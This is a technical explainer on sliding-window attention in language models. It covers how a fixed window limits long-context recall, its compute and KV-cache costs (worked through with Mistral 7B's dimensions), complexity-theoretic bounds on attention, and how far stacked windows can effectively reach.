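# Long-context recall in language models with windowed attention: what a fixed window costs and what retrieval can restore

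## What is windowed attention, and what does it leave out?

In a language model with windowed attention, also called sliding-window attention, each position in a text has direct access to only a fixed number of the most recent positions. This reduces the computation needed to process long texts, but a fact from early in a long document may fall outside the window by the time a question about it arrives. Researchers have proposed several ways to recover such facts.

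### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The context length, N, is the number of tokens the model has received or produced so far. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) presented a much-studied model with seven billion parameters, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a window of 4,096 tokens. How much text that window holds depends on the language. In *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026) ran the model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, over the same 1,997 news sentences in fifteen languages. They counted about 29 tokens per sentence in English and 203 in Telugu, so the window holds about 140 of these sentences in English and 20 in Telugu.

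The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and sends it through a stack of layers. Mistral 7B has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector as a residual stream, a running sum that each layer reads and adds its result to. Each token has its own stream. Each layer has a feed-forward part, which works on each stream separately, and an attention part, which copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of a later one. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into probabilities for the next token.

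Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. Whatever a window blocks there, the rest of the layer cannot supply.

### One attention step

The standard recipe comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the design that most language models still follow. From each token's stream the layer computes three vectors by multiplying with learned matrices. The query represents what this position is looking for, the key is what other positions' queries match against, and the value is the content that gets copied when the match is good. For a given query q, the layer computes

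```
score of token j     s_j = (q · k_j) / √d
weight of token j    a_j = exp(s_j) / (sum of exp(s_m) over all readable tokens m)
output               sum of a_j · v_j over all readable tokens j
```

where k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, and d is the number of entries in a key. The middle line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. Without the division by √d, scores would grow with the length of the vectors, and the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token.

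After the five tokens "code", "7", ";", "say", "code", the next token should be "7". In this example, which uses invented numbers, keys have four entries, so √d = 2, and the query of the last token is (2, 2, 0, 0).

| Position | Token | Key | q · k | Score | Weight, full attention | Weight, window of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | code | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | (2, 2, 0, 0) | 8 | 4 | 0.88 | 0 |
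| 3 | ; | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 4 | say | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 5 | code | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

The key of "7" fits the query so well because an earlier layer has already written into the stream of "7" that the token before it was "code". Elhage and colleagues call the attention heads that use this information induction heads, and found that they develop only in models with at least two attention layers. A head is one copy of the attention step with its own matrices, and Mistral 7B runs 32 in parallel in every layer. With full attention, in which each token can read every earlier token, "7" gets 88% of the weight, so the output is mostly the value of "7".

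In the last column, the "7" is outside the window. Softmax still makes the three weights add up to one, so the head outputs a mixture of the wrong values at full weight. The weights don't show that a much better match was one token outside the window.

The same property causes models trained with full attention to put unneeded weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. These tokens are usually called attention sinks. Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026), in *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, explain that performance collapses once the window moves past these tokens, and that a simple fix is to keep the first four readable at all times.

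### The two masks

A mask settles which tokens a query may read. The program sets every forbidden score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero. In models that generate text the mask always forbids later tokens. A windowed mask also forbids distant earlier ones: token i may read token j only if 0 ≤ i − j < W, where W is the size of the window. For five tokens and W = 3:

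```
             Full attention        Windowed attention, W = 3
reads →      1  2  3  4  5         1  2  3  4  5
token 1      x  .  .  .  .         x  .  .  .  .
token 2      x  x  .  .  .         x  x  .  .  .
token 3      x  x  x  .  .         x  x  x  .  .
token 4      x  x  x  x  .         .  x  x  x  .
token 5      x  x  x  x  x         .  .  x  x  x
```

The first three tokens can still attend to every token before them. Token 4 can't attend to token 1, and token 5 can't attend to tokens 1 or 2. Because the window moves with each token, adjacent tokens always share a window, which isn't true when the text is cut into separate blocks.

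W counts the current token here, so W = 3 means the token itself and the two before it. Not everyone counts this way, so the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka recommends an off-by-one test near the boundary. Jiang and colleagues describe the window in one place as at most W tokens and in another as positions i − W to i, which is W + 1 tokens.

Information can still get past the mask indirectly. In one layer, token 4 attends to the "7", and in the next, token 5 attends to token 4. But token 4 would have to pick up the "7" before the second "code" appears, when nothing in the text yet shows that it will be needed. Jiang and colleagues calculate that information could in theory travel about 131,000 tokens this way across Mistral's 32 layers, but in tests by Kannekanti and colleagues, the model recalled no hidden number from beyond its window.

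### The KV cache and the two phases of inference

A model answers a prompt in two phases, prefill and decoding. During prefill, it can process many prompt tokens at once because they are all already available. During decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, using the keys and values of all the tokens before it. These keys and values do not change, so the model computes them once and stores them in the KV cache. It does not store old queries because it never uses them again. Under full attention, the cache grows with every token, and the model rereads all of it to generate each new one.

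A windowed layer needs only the last W entries. Jiang and colleagues use a rolling buffer, in which the entry for position i goes into slot i mod W and overwrites whatever was there. With four slots and the text "The cat sat on the mat", the second "the" replaces the first and "mat" replaces "cat".

Masking and overwriting are separate decisions, however. As Sebastian Raschka points out, a program can apply the windowed mask and still keep the whole cache, which saves computation but little memory. If the program overwrites the old keys and values, a method that goes back for distant text cannot fetch them unless it kept a copy elsewhere.

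### Position: RoPE and NoPE

The attention formula by itself takes no account of distance, so most models add a signal for it.

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on position only through the distance between their tokens.

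A model with no position encoding (NoPE) gets no explicit signal about token positions. It can still recover their order because the causal mask lets the first token attend to one token, the second to two, and so on. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) proved that, with suitable weights, the first layer can work out each token's absolute position.

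### How to test recall

Recall here means using a specific piece of earlier text correctly when the task requires it. Researchers usually measure it with a needle test, in which they hide a short fact in a long filler text, ask the model for it at the end, and repeat with different text lengths and hiding places. In 2023, a developer with the user name gkamradt published code for such a test as *Needle In A Haystack*, and people still use that name.

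The simplest form, the passkey test, comes from Mohtashami and Jaggi's *Random-Access Infinite Context Length for Transformers* (2023). They placed a pass key, a number between 1 and 50,000, at a random point in filler that repeated a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, and ended the prompt with a request for the key. They averaged over 50 random keys and counted a trial as a success if the first whole number in the model's output was the key. LLaMA 7B, a full-attention model trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens, found the key in prompts up to slightly longer than that and failed completely on longer ones.

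The model could attend to every token, so a window did not cause that failure. The model failed at length extrapolation, which means handling texts longer than any in its training. A failed needle test therefore does not prove that a window is to blame. To establish that, an experimenter has to vary the distance between the fact and the question, or rerun the same weights with the window switched off.

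A pass, too, can mean little. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, tested 17 models and found nearly perfect scores on the single needle, followed in almost every case by large drops on harder tasks as the text grew. Their suite has 13 tasks in four groups:

- **Retrieval.** The needles are sentences that assign a "special magic number" to a keyword. Some tasks add decoys with other keywords, up to a haystack made of nothing else; others ask for several numbers at once.
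- **Variable tracking.** Statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 lie scattered through the text, and the model must list every variable that holds 12345.
- **Word counting.** The model must name the most frequent words in a very long list.
- **Question answering.** The paragraph with the answer sits among unrelated paragraphs from the same dataset.

These tasks differ in how much of the text a model with windowed attention needs to use. Finding a single needle requires access to one distant passage, while variable tracking requires access to several passages that depend on one another. In word counting, the evidence is spread over the entire text, so a method that retrieves a few relevant passages may do well on the first two tasks but poorly on this one.

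Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples per task at each length from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and checked whether the expected answers appeared in the output. They define a model's "effective length" as the greatest length at which its average score exceeds that of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. All 17 models had claimed context lengths of at least 32,000 tokens, but only half exceeded this threshold at that length. The threshold is a convention, and choosing a different reference model would change it.

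### From Longformer to hybrid models

Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that attention over very long sequences could be limited to a neighbourhood. Beltagy, Peters and Cohan (2020) applied the idea to long documents in *Longformer*, naming the Sparse Transformer of 2019 as the closest forerunner. They mainly used it for tasks such as classification and question answering, where the whole text is present from the start, so the window extended half its width to each side. They judged windows alone too inflexible for such tasks and gave a few chosen tokens, such as those of a question, full access to the text. Mistral 7B v0.1 (2023) used a backward-looking window in every layer, without such exceptions; version 0.2 dropped the window. Later designs mostly combine windowed and full-attention layers. *InfiX-V1* (2026), for example, has three windowed layers for each full-attention layer.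 Such models are called hybrids, as are those that combine full attention with recurrent layers, which carry a running state from token to token. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) examines both types, and a variant that uses NoPE (no positional encoding) in the full-attention layers only.

### The trade-off

Jiang and colleagues report that Mistral's window cuts the cache to an eighth of its full size at 32,000 tokens. It also cuts coverage, the share of the earlier text that a token can attend to directly in at least one layer, to an eighth. Halving the window would halve both again, because the cache shrinks by dropping text that the model can then no longer attend to. Jiang and colleagues also report that the window did not reduce model quality. But their benchmarks are mostly general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and short programming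 problems, whose prompts seldom exceed 4,096 tokens, the length of the window.

The proposed remedies keep the window and add something to it. One addition is a fixed-size memory, such as the state of a recurrent layer, that takes in every token. According to *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), the model then has exact access to the window but only a compressed record of everything before it. Designers can instead leave some layers with full attention, which restores direct access to the whole text, but the cache in those layers keeps growing. With retrieval, the program stores the distant text in chunks, scores the chunks against the current query and lets the model read only the best few. Mohtashami and Jaggi did this with chunks of 50 tokens. The model then reads little at each step, but it still has to search the whole store, and it still can't read a fact in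 a chunk that scores badly.

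## How much does attention cost with and without a window?

Attention's two main requirements are arithmetic to compare queries with keys and memory to store the KV cache. A few of the model's dimensions are enough to calculate both.

### Comparisons

Under full attention, token i reads i tokens. With a window this still holds for the first W tokens, and each of the N − W tokens after them reads exactly W. The number of query-key pairs in a layer is therefore

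```
full attention        1 + 2 + ... + N         =  N(N + 1)/2
windowed attention    W(W + 1)/2 + (N − W)W   =  NW − W(W − 1)/2     (for N ≥ W)
```

For five tokens and a window of three, this gives 15 for full attention and 12 for windowed attention, which match the numbers of crosses in the two masks drawn earlier. Doubling the length of a long text roughly quadruples the full-attention count and doubles the windowed one.

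Mistral 7B has a window of 4,096 tokens, so a text of 131,072 tokens is 32 windows long. That is far beyond the model's listed context length of 8,192 tokens, and the example uses only the model's dimensions. At this length, full attention computes about 8.59 billion token pairs per layer and windowed attention about 0.53 billion, a sixteenth as many. The reduction is 16-fold rather than 32-fold because the average token under full attention attends to only half the text. For the last token, which attends to all of it, the reduction is 32-fold.

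Storing one head's 8.59 billion scores at two bytes each would take 16 GiB. Programs such as FlashAttention avoid storing them all by working in blocks and keeping running totals, but they still compute every score.

### Memory

The size of the KV cache is

```
bytes  =  2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens held
```

The factor of 2 is there because the cache stores both a key and a value for each token. The head dimension, the d of the attention formula, is 128 in Mistral. KV heads are the separate sets of keys and values in a layer. Mistral has 32 query heads but 8 KV heads, so four query heads share each set, and the cache is a quarter of the size it would be without sharing.

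With 16-bit (two-byte) numbers, each token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB. Full attention over 131,072 tokens therefore needs 16 GiB of memory, while the 4,096-token window needs 512 MiB.

In a 32-layer hybrid model with full attention in one layer out of four, 8 layers would hold the whole text and use 4 GiB in total. The other 24 would each hold one window and use 384 MiB in total.

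| Design, at N = 131,072 | Pairs in all 32 layers | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| All layers full | 275 billion | 16 GiB |
| One layer in four full | 81 billion | 4.4 GiB |
| All layers windowed | 17 billion | 0.5 GiB |

The full layers account for nearly all of the hybrid's cost. If f is the share of layers with full attention, the hybrid's cache is this fraction of the all-full cache:

```
f + (1 − f) × W/N
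```

As the text grows, the second term shrinks towards zero while the first stays constant, so the saving cannot exceed a factor of 1/f. With f = 1/4 the limit is 4, and the example already reaches 3.7. The same limit applies to the saving in pairs. Cutting the window from 4,096 tokens to 1,024 would only reduce the hybrid's cache from 4.4 to 4.1 GiB. To make the cache much smaller, a designer has to remove full layers or reduce the memory each one uses, for example by sharing keys and values among more heads.

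### When the window starts to matter

Attention is only part of a model's work. For every token, the model also multiplies vectors by its weight matrices, and this takes the same effort at any context length. With Mistral's dimensions, the multiplications per token are

```
feed-forward matrices         3 × 4,096 × 14,336 × 32                        =  5.64 billion
attention matrices            (2 × 4,096 × 4,096 + 2 × 4,096 × 1,024) × 32   =  1.34 billion
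output matrix                 4,096 × 32,000                                 =  0.13 billion
total for the weights                                                           7.11 billion

attention, per visible token  2 × 128 × 32 heads × 32 layers                 =  262,144
```

In the last line, each head uses 128 multiplications to compute the score and 128 to add the value for each token it attends to. Dividing 7.11 billion by 262,144 gives about 27,000, so attention takes as many multiplications as all the weight matrices together when a token attends to about 27,000 others. For a whole prompt, the two are equal at about 54,000 tokens, because the average token attends to half of the prompt.

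By this count, the window removes only about 3% of the prefill arithmetic at Mistral's listed length of 8,192 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, full attention for the last token would take nearly five times as much arithmetic as the weights, whereas windowed attention takes 15% as much as the weights.

During decoding, fetching numbers from memory often limits speed more than multiplying them does. Mistral's weights take about 14.2 billion bytes at 16 bits each, and a full-attention cache reaches that size at about 108,000 tokens. But a server that answers several prompts together can fetch the weights once for all of them, while each prompt needs its own cache. With eight prompts, the caches together become larger than the weights at about 13,600 tokens per prompt. So a window can become worthwhile at much shorter contexts on a busy server than on a private computer.

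### Measurements on one GPU

Kannekanti and colleagues measured these costs on a single NVIDIA T4, a graphics processor with 14.56 GiB of usable memory. They compared Mistral 7B with Qwen2.5-7B, a full-attention model of similar size with 28 layers and 4 KV heads, whose cache takes 56 KiB per token. Both models had 4-bit weights and a 16-bit cache and handled one prompt at a time. The memory tests used random tokens as prompts. Times in the table are rounded to whole milliseconds. "Copy" is the time to copy the cache once, which the researchers measured separately, and "memory" is peak memory use excluding the weights.

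| Prompt length | Mistral, ms per new token | Mistral, copy (ms) | Mistral, memory (GiB) | Qwen2.5, ms per new token | Qwen2.5, copy (ms) | Qwen2.5, memory (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 47 | 2 | 0.32 | 48 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 4K | 82 | 9 | 0.70 | 56 | 4 | 0.45 |
| 16K | 82 | 9 | 0.83 | 81 | 16 | 1.18 |
| 32K | 82 | 9 | 0.83 | 114 | 32 | 2.32 |
| 64K | 82 | 9 | 0.83 | 185 | 66 | 4.60 |

The stored caches were exactly the size the formula gives. Mistral's stopped growing at 512 MiB, and Qwen2.5's reached 3.5 GiB at 64K tokens. But peak memory determines whether a prompt fits, and for Qwen2.5 at 64K tokens it was 31% larger than the cache.

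The windowed model decoded more slowly than the full-attention model at 4K tokens, at about the same speed at 16K, and more than twice as fast at 64K. Part of this pattern comes from the software. The library the researchers used copies the whole key-value cache each time it adds a token, which takes about 17 to 20 ms per GiB. For Qwen2.5, this copying accounts for roughly half of the growth in step time between 1K and 64K. A program that reserves the memory in advance would avoid this copying, so the full-attention model would decode faster at long lengths than it did here.

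Mistral's step time rises from 49 ms at 2K tokens to 82 ms at 4K, and copying explains only about 4 ms of the increase. The increase coincides with the library's sliding-window code becoming active, but the researchers did not find the cause. Neither model's times reflect its design alone, so the break-even point near 16K tokens is specific to this library and processor.

The copying problem affects prefill less. As the prompt grew from 1K to 64K tokens, Mistral's prefill speed fell from 1,081 to 793 tokens per second and Qwen2.5's from 1,202 to 394. Based on the multiplication count above, Qwen2.5's speed should have fallen only to about 630. Attention presumably ran less efficiently than the weight multiplications on this processor. If so, counting multiplications understates how much time a window saves.

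The same tests included the original LLaMA 7B, which has full attention and a separate KV head for each of its 32 query heads. Its cache takes 512 KiB per token, nine times as much as Qwen2.5's, and the model ran out of memory at 32K tokens. Sharing keys and values thus let a small processor handle a long text without a window. But sharing only divides the cache size by a constant, so the cache still grows with every token.

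### Could full attention be cheaper?

All these counts describe the obvious method, which scores every pair. The input to a head is only three tables of N × d numbers, where d is the head dimension, and the output is a fourth, so a faster method might compute the output without scoring every pair. Theorists call an algorithm truly subquadratic if its running time is at most N^(2−q) for some fixed q > 0. They usually drop the causal mask, which changes the count by a factor of about two but does not change the exponent.

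For one kind of input, Alman and Song, in *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries*, gave an algorithm in 2023 that runs in nearly linear time. It replaces the exponential in the softmax with a polynomial. In the crudest version, exp(x) ≈ 1 + x, and then

```
sum of exp(q · k_j) v_j   ≈   sum of (1 + q · k_j) v_j   =   (sum of v_j)  +  q · (sum of k_j v_jᵀ)
```

The sums in brackets do not depend on the query, so the program computes them once and uses them for all N queries. Because the sums have a fixed size, they cannot store an arbitrarily long text exactly. Larger scores need polynomials of higher degree, which need more sums. Alman and Song let d grow in proportion to log N and let B be the largest entry in the queries, keys and values. They proved that the method takes nearly linear time, with an error smaller than any chosen power of 1/N, as long as B grows more slowly than √(log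 N).

This condition excludes the heads that matter most for recall. Alman and Song divide the dot product by d, so no score can exceed B². For one token among 131,072 to get half the weight when the others all score zero, its score must be about 11.8, the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, N. In general the score must grow like log N, so B must grow like √(log N). If B grows more slowly, attention can still average over the text but cannot single out one token.

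Alman and Song proved that at the threshold, where B is a suitable multiple of √(log N), no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee that small an error if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

### The hypothesis behind the lower bound

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns a logic problem called k-SAT. The input is a list of clauses, each joining up to k true-or-false variables, or their negations, with "or". The task is to decide whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Trying all choices for n variables takes about 2^n steps. Under SETH, nothing much faster works for every k, meaning that for each ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT in 2^((1−ε)n) steps.

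The connection to quadratic time comes from splitting the variables into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible settings. Each setting becomes a vector with one entry per clause, 0 if the setting makes the clause true and 1 if it doesn't. The formula has a solution exactly when some vector from one half and some vector from the other have no 1 in the same place, which makes their dot product zero. Finding such a pair is the Orthogonal Vectors problem. Checking every pair takes N² = 2^n comparisons. An algorithm that needed only N^1.9 would solve k-SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps for every k, which would contradict SETH.

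Alman and Song started from the related problem of finding a pair of vectors nearly as close together as the closest pair. They used the vectors as queries and keys, so that close pairs produced the largest attention weights, and padded them so that the division in the softmax did not hide those weights. A truly subquadratic algorithm for attention would then find such a pair in truly subquadratic time, which Rubinstein had ruled out in 2018, again assuming SETH.

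Their theorem left a gap because it only ruled out extremely small errors. An algorithm with an error of N^(−100) might still have been fast, and its output would have been indistinguishable from the exact one. Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) closed the gap in September 2026 with *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard*. They showed that under SETH, when values lie between 0 and 1, no truly subquadratic algorithm can guarantee a maximum error below 1/2 on all inputs, which is no better than always answering 1/2. They also showed that under SETH, even a program that first spends a long time preparing the KV cache cannot guarantee finding the few keys that hold much of the weight in less than nearly linear time per new token. This would limit retrieval too, but only for methods that must succeed on every possible input.

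### October 2026

SETH is false. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, with a machine-checked proof, that solves k-SAT for every fixed k in fewer steps than SETH allows, and Anthropic published one of its own soon after. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as

```
2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))
```

The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. This refutes both SETH and the weaker Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which even 3-SAT takes 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0.

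The theorems of Alman and Song and of Haverbeck and colleagues are still correct as implications, but their premise is false, so they no longer give any reason to think that attention is hard. They aren't evidence that it is easy either, because the reductions turn a fast attention algorithm into a fast SAT algorithm, and no known reduction goes the other way. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true.

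The new algorithms have no direct practical use. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used OpenAI's parameters to calculate that the faster of the two versions in OpenAI's paper amounts to exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store.

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to a weaker assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It only rules out algorithms that take 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps on a formula of length L, so the new algorithms, which are slower, don't contradict it. Many lower bounds for problems that take exponential time still hold under this assumption with slightly smaller exponents, but the bounds for attention do not. An N^1.9 algorithm for attention would yield a SAT algorithm with about 2^(0.95n) steps, which the Satisfiability Hypothesis does not rule out.

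### What still supports a quadratic bound

Some lower bounds for attention rest on a weaker assumption than SETH, the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. It states that no truly subquadratic algorithm solves the Orthogonal Vectors problem once the vectors have c · log N entries for a large enough c. SETH implies this hypothesis, but the hypothesis could hold even if SETH is false. According to Huang and Chen (2026), in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension*, a 2023 proof by Duman Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde needs only this hypothesis. The proof covers exact and approximate attention whenever the head dimension grows faster than log N. Under the same hypothesis, Huang and Chen extend near-quadratic hardness to any head dimension that grows with N, however slowly. Basing Alman and Song's bound on this hypothesis would first require checking that Rubinstein's theorem also holds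 under it.

In *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers*, Saha, Ye and colleagues (2026) proved that if either SETH or a version of the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis for triples of vectors holds, computing a whole model takes nearly as many steps as computing each of its heads separately. A model with L layers and H heads per layer therefore needs nearly L × H × N² steps. The version for triples is also still open, so this result keeps some support.

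The strength of this support is hard to judge. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, reports that the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis is unresolved even for pairs. The best known algorithm takes N^(2 − 1/O(log c)) steps for vectors with c · log N entries, so its advantage over exhaustive search shrinks as the vectors get longer. Chukhin also proved that exhaustive search is nearly optimal for circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of levels, on vectors whose length is a suitable power of log N. This bound needs no hypothesis, but it does not cover ordinary programs, which are not restricted in that way.

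Otherwise the hypothesis rests mainly on the failure of many people to find a faster algorithm, which may be weak evidence. Earlier in October 2026, as Chukhin recounts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted another famous conjecture of this type, that deciding whether three of n given numbers add up to zero takes nearly n² steps. Their algorithm takes about n^1.9992 steps.

One lower bound on attention's computation relies on no unproved hypothesis, but it covers an unusual case. Saha and colleagues considered models whose vectors are as wide as the text is long. They proved that computing such a model with arithmetic operations, exponentials and logarithms takes nearly L × H × N^ω operations if ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is greater than 2. OpenAI proved in November 2026 that it is. Bill Gasarch reports, in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix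 Mult* (2026), that multiplying two n × n matrices with arithmetic operations takes at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. An algorithm from October matches that exponent, so ω is 2.25. The bound doesn't cover Mistral's heads on a text of 131,072 tokens, because their vectors have 128 numbers, about a thousandth of the text's length.

None of these bounds applies to windowed attention, which skips most of the pairs and computes a different output from full attention. Retrieval also skips pairs, but it requires a search.

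### A faster exact method for small heads

If the head dimension is fixed while the text grows, full attention does have truly subquadratic algorithms, even with large entries. Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature*, found the first, with a running time of about N^(2 − 1/d). In November 2026 Huang and Chen improved this to about

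```
N^(2 − 2/(⌊d/2⌋ + 1))
```

where ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. Both algorithms compute the output to any chosen precision, and a smaller error adds little time.

If a key's score is M below the best key's score, its weight is at most e^(−M) times the best key's weight. The algorithm can therefore ignore every key whose score is more than a few multiples of log N below the maximum. The remaining keys all lie on one side of a plane in d-dimensional space, and geometric search structures can find them in groups without testing each key. Scores within a group are close together, so a polynomial again replaces the exponential and many queries can share the same sums.

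The saving shrinks with each added dimension because the geometric problem gets harder. The last column of this table divides N² by Huang and Chen's bound at N = 131,072, ignoring all hidden factors.

| Head dimension | Exponent, Gupta and colleagues | Exponent, Huang and Chen | Saving at N = 131,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 131,072 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 1.33 | 2,580 |
| 8 | 1.88 | 1.60 | 111 |
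| 128 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 1.4 |

Going much further would mean progress on the older maximum inner product problem, which is to find each query's largest dot product with any point in a given set. Huang and Chen showed that a single call to an attention algorithm solves this problem for whole numbers. They use the points as both keys and values, and multiply the queries by a large constant so that the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the best points. Rounding then recovers the exact maximum. In four or more dimensions, a better exponent for attention would therefore improve on the best known algorithms for maximum inner product, whose exponents date from the 1990s.

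Gupta and colleagues point out that their method also works on large heads if the table of queries or keys has low rank, meaning that its vectors all lie in a space of few dimensions. For an ordinary head with 128 dimensions, the factor of 1.4 is too small to matter, because the formula leaves out powers of log N and constants depending on d that could easily cancel it. Mistral's window, by comparison, cuts the number of pairs by a factor of 16 on the same text.

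## How far back can a stack of windows really see?

Stacked windowed layers can pass information from stream to stream, beyond the window of any single layer. The maximum distance it could travel this way is easy to calculate, but it is harder to establish how much of it arrives in usable form. Two experiments from 2026 seem at first to have opposite results on this question.

### Nominal reach

The nominal reach of L windowed layers, the greatest distance over which information could pass through them, is L(W − 1) tokens. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this by induction on the number of layers.

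Before the first layer, the stream of token i depends only on token i, so the reach is zero. Now suppose that after L layers every stream depends on tokens up to L(W − 1) positions back and on nothing earlier. The next layer lets token i read the streams of tokens i − (W − 1) to i. The earliest of these depends on tokens as far back as

```
i − (W − 1) − L(W − 1)  =  i − (L + 1)(W − 1)
```

The ranges of neighbouring streams overlap, so no token in between drops out, and the formula also holds for L + 1 layers.

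In the earlier five-token example, "7" is three positions before the last "code", which is outside a window of three but within the nominal reach of two layers, which is four. For Mistral 7B the reach is 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 tokens, in line with the figure of about 131,000 that Jiang and colleagues give. A fact at exactly that distance can reach the last token by only one route, in which each of the 32 layers moves it the full 4,095 positions. Nearer facts have many routes, but the formula does not measure how much information survives on any of them.

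### Dilution and the residual stream

Effective reach is the distance over which earlier tokens measurably influence the output. Guangxuan Xiao argued in a 2025 blog post that it is far shorter than the nominal reach. According to the summary in MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, effective reach stays on the order of W however many layers the model has. Xiao assumes that every head gives each token in its window the same weight, 1/W, regardless of content.

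Leave out the residual stream at first, so that each layer replaces a token's vector with the average of the W vectors in its window. Let P_L(d) be the share of the result after L layers that comes from the token d positions back. Then

```
P_L(d)  =  (1/W) × [ P_(L−1)(d) + P_(L−1)(d−1) + ... + P_(L−1)(d−W+1) ]
```

The same formula describes the total of L throws of a die with faces numbered 0 to W − 1. With many throws, the total follows a bell curve with mean L(W − 1)/2 and standard deviation of about 0.29 W√L. For Mistral's dimensions, the influence is centred about 65,500 tokens back, with a standard deviation of about 6,700 tokens. Even at the peak, a single token supplies only about 1/16,800 of the result.

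Deng and colleagues and the blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) both take two standard deviations, 0.58 W√L, as the effective range. But this is the width of the band, whose centre moves back in proportion to depth, so averaging by itself blurs distant text without putting it out of reach. Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures*, point to a similar bell-shaped pattern in deep convolutional networks.

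The residual stream changes the picture because each layer adds to a token's vector instead of replacing it. Xiao models this as a weighted average:

```
new vector  =  α × old vector  +  (1 − α) × average over the window
```

with α usually between 0.9 and 0.99. Information now stays where it is in most layers, and every hop to a later token multiplies its strength by 1 − α. For α = 0.95, *Stacking SWA Notes* gives the remaining strength as 0.05 after one hop, 0.0025 after two and 0.000125 after three. A token d positions back needs about d/W hops, which leads to the bound

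```
influence at distance d   ≤   C × (1 − α)^(d/W)
```

If 1% is the smallest influence that counts, the effective reach is W × 4.6 / (−ln(1 − α)). That is 2W for α = 0.9 and about 1.5W for α = 0.95, or roughly 8,200 and 6,300 tokens in Mistral. The formula does not include the number of layers, which leads to the conclusion that adding layers does not extend the reach.

That conclusion treats C as a constant, however, and C grows with depth. Two hops can take place in any two of 32 layers, which makes 496 possible pairs. Under Xiao's own assumptions, the share of influence that arrives by exactly k hops is the binomial probability of k successes in L trials, each with chance 1 − α. For 32 layers and α = 0.95, this gives 19% for no hop, 33% for one, 27% for two, 14% for three and 7% for more. Adding up the random lengths of the hops shows how much of the total influence comes from far away:

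| Layers (α = 0.95) | From beyond 1 window | From beyond 2 windows | From beyond 3 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 64 | 68% | 31% | 10% |

So depth does extend the reach in this model, because the average number of hops is L(1 − α). The practical conclusion still holds for a model as deep as Mistral, since almost nothing arrives from more than three windows back, although the nominal reach is nearly 32 windows.

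The assumption of equal weights is the weak point of this argument. The attention head in the five-token example gave 88% of its weight to one token, and a chain of such heads could pass a fact along with little dilution. A fact can also remain readable when 1 − α is small, because a later head can select just the directions of the stream in which an earlier layer wrote that fact.

But the heads along the way would have to select the fact before the question arrives. In *CItruS*, Bai, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared the tokens a document attends to with those a later instruction attends to, using Mistral 7B Instruct and a dataset of questions about research papers. For each layer, they listed the 20 cached tokens that received the most attention from a passage of the document and the 20 that received the most from the instruction. In the middle layers, fewer than a fifth of the tokens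 were on both lists. Tokens in the middle of a document therefore mostly attend to something other than the tokens needed to answer the question.

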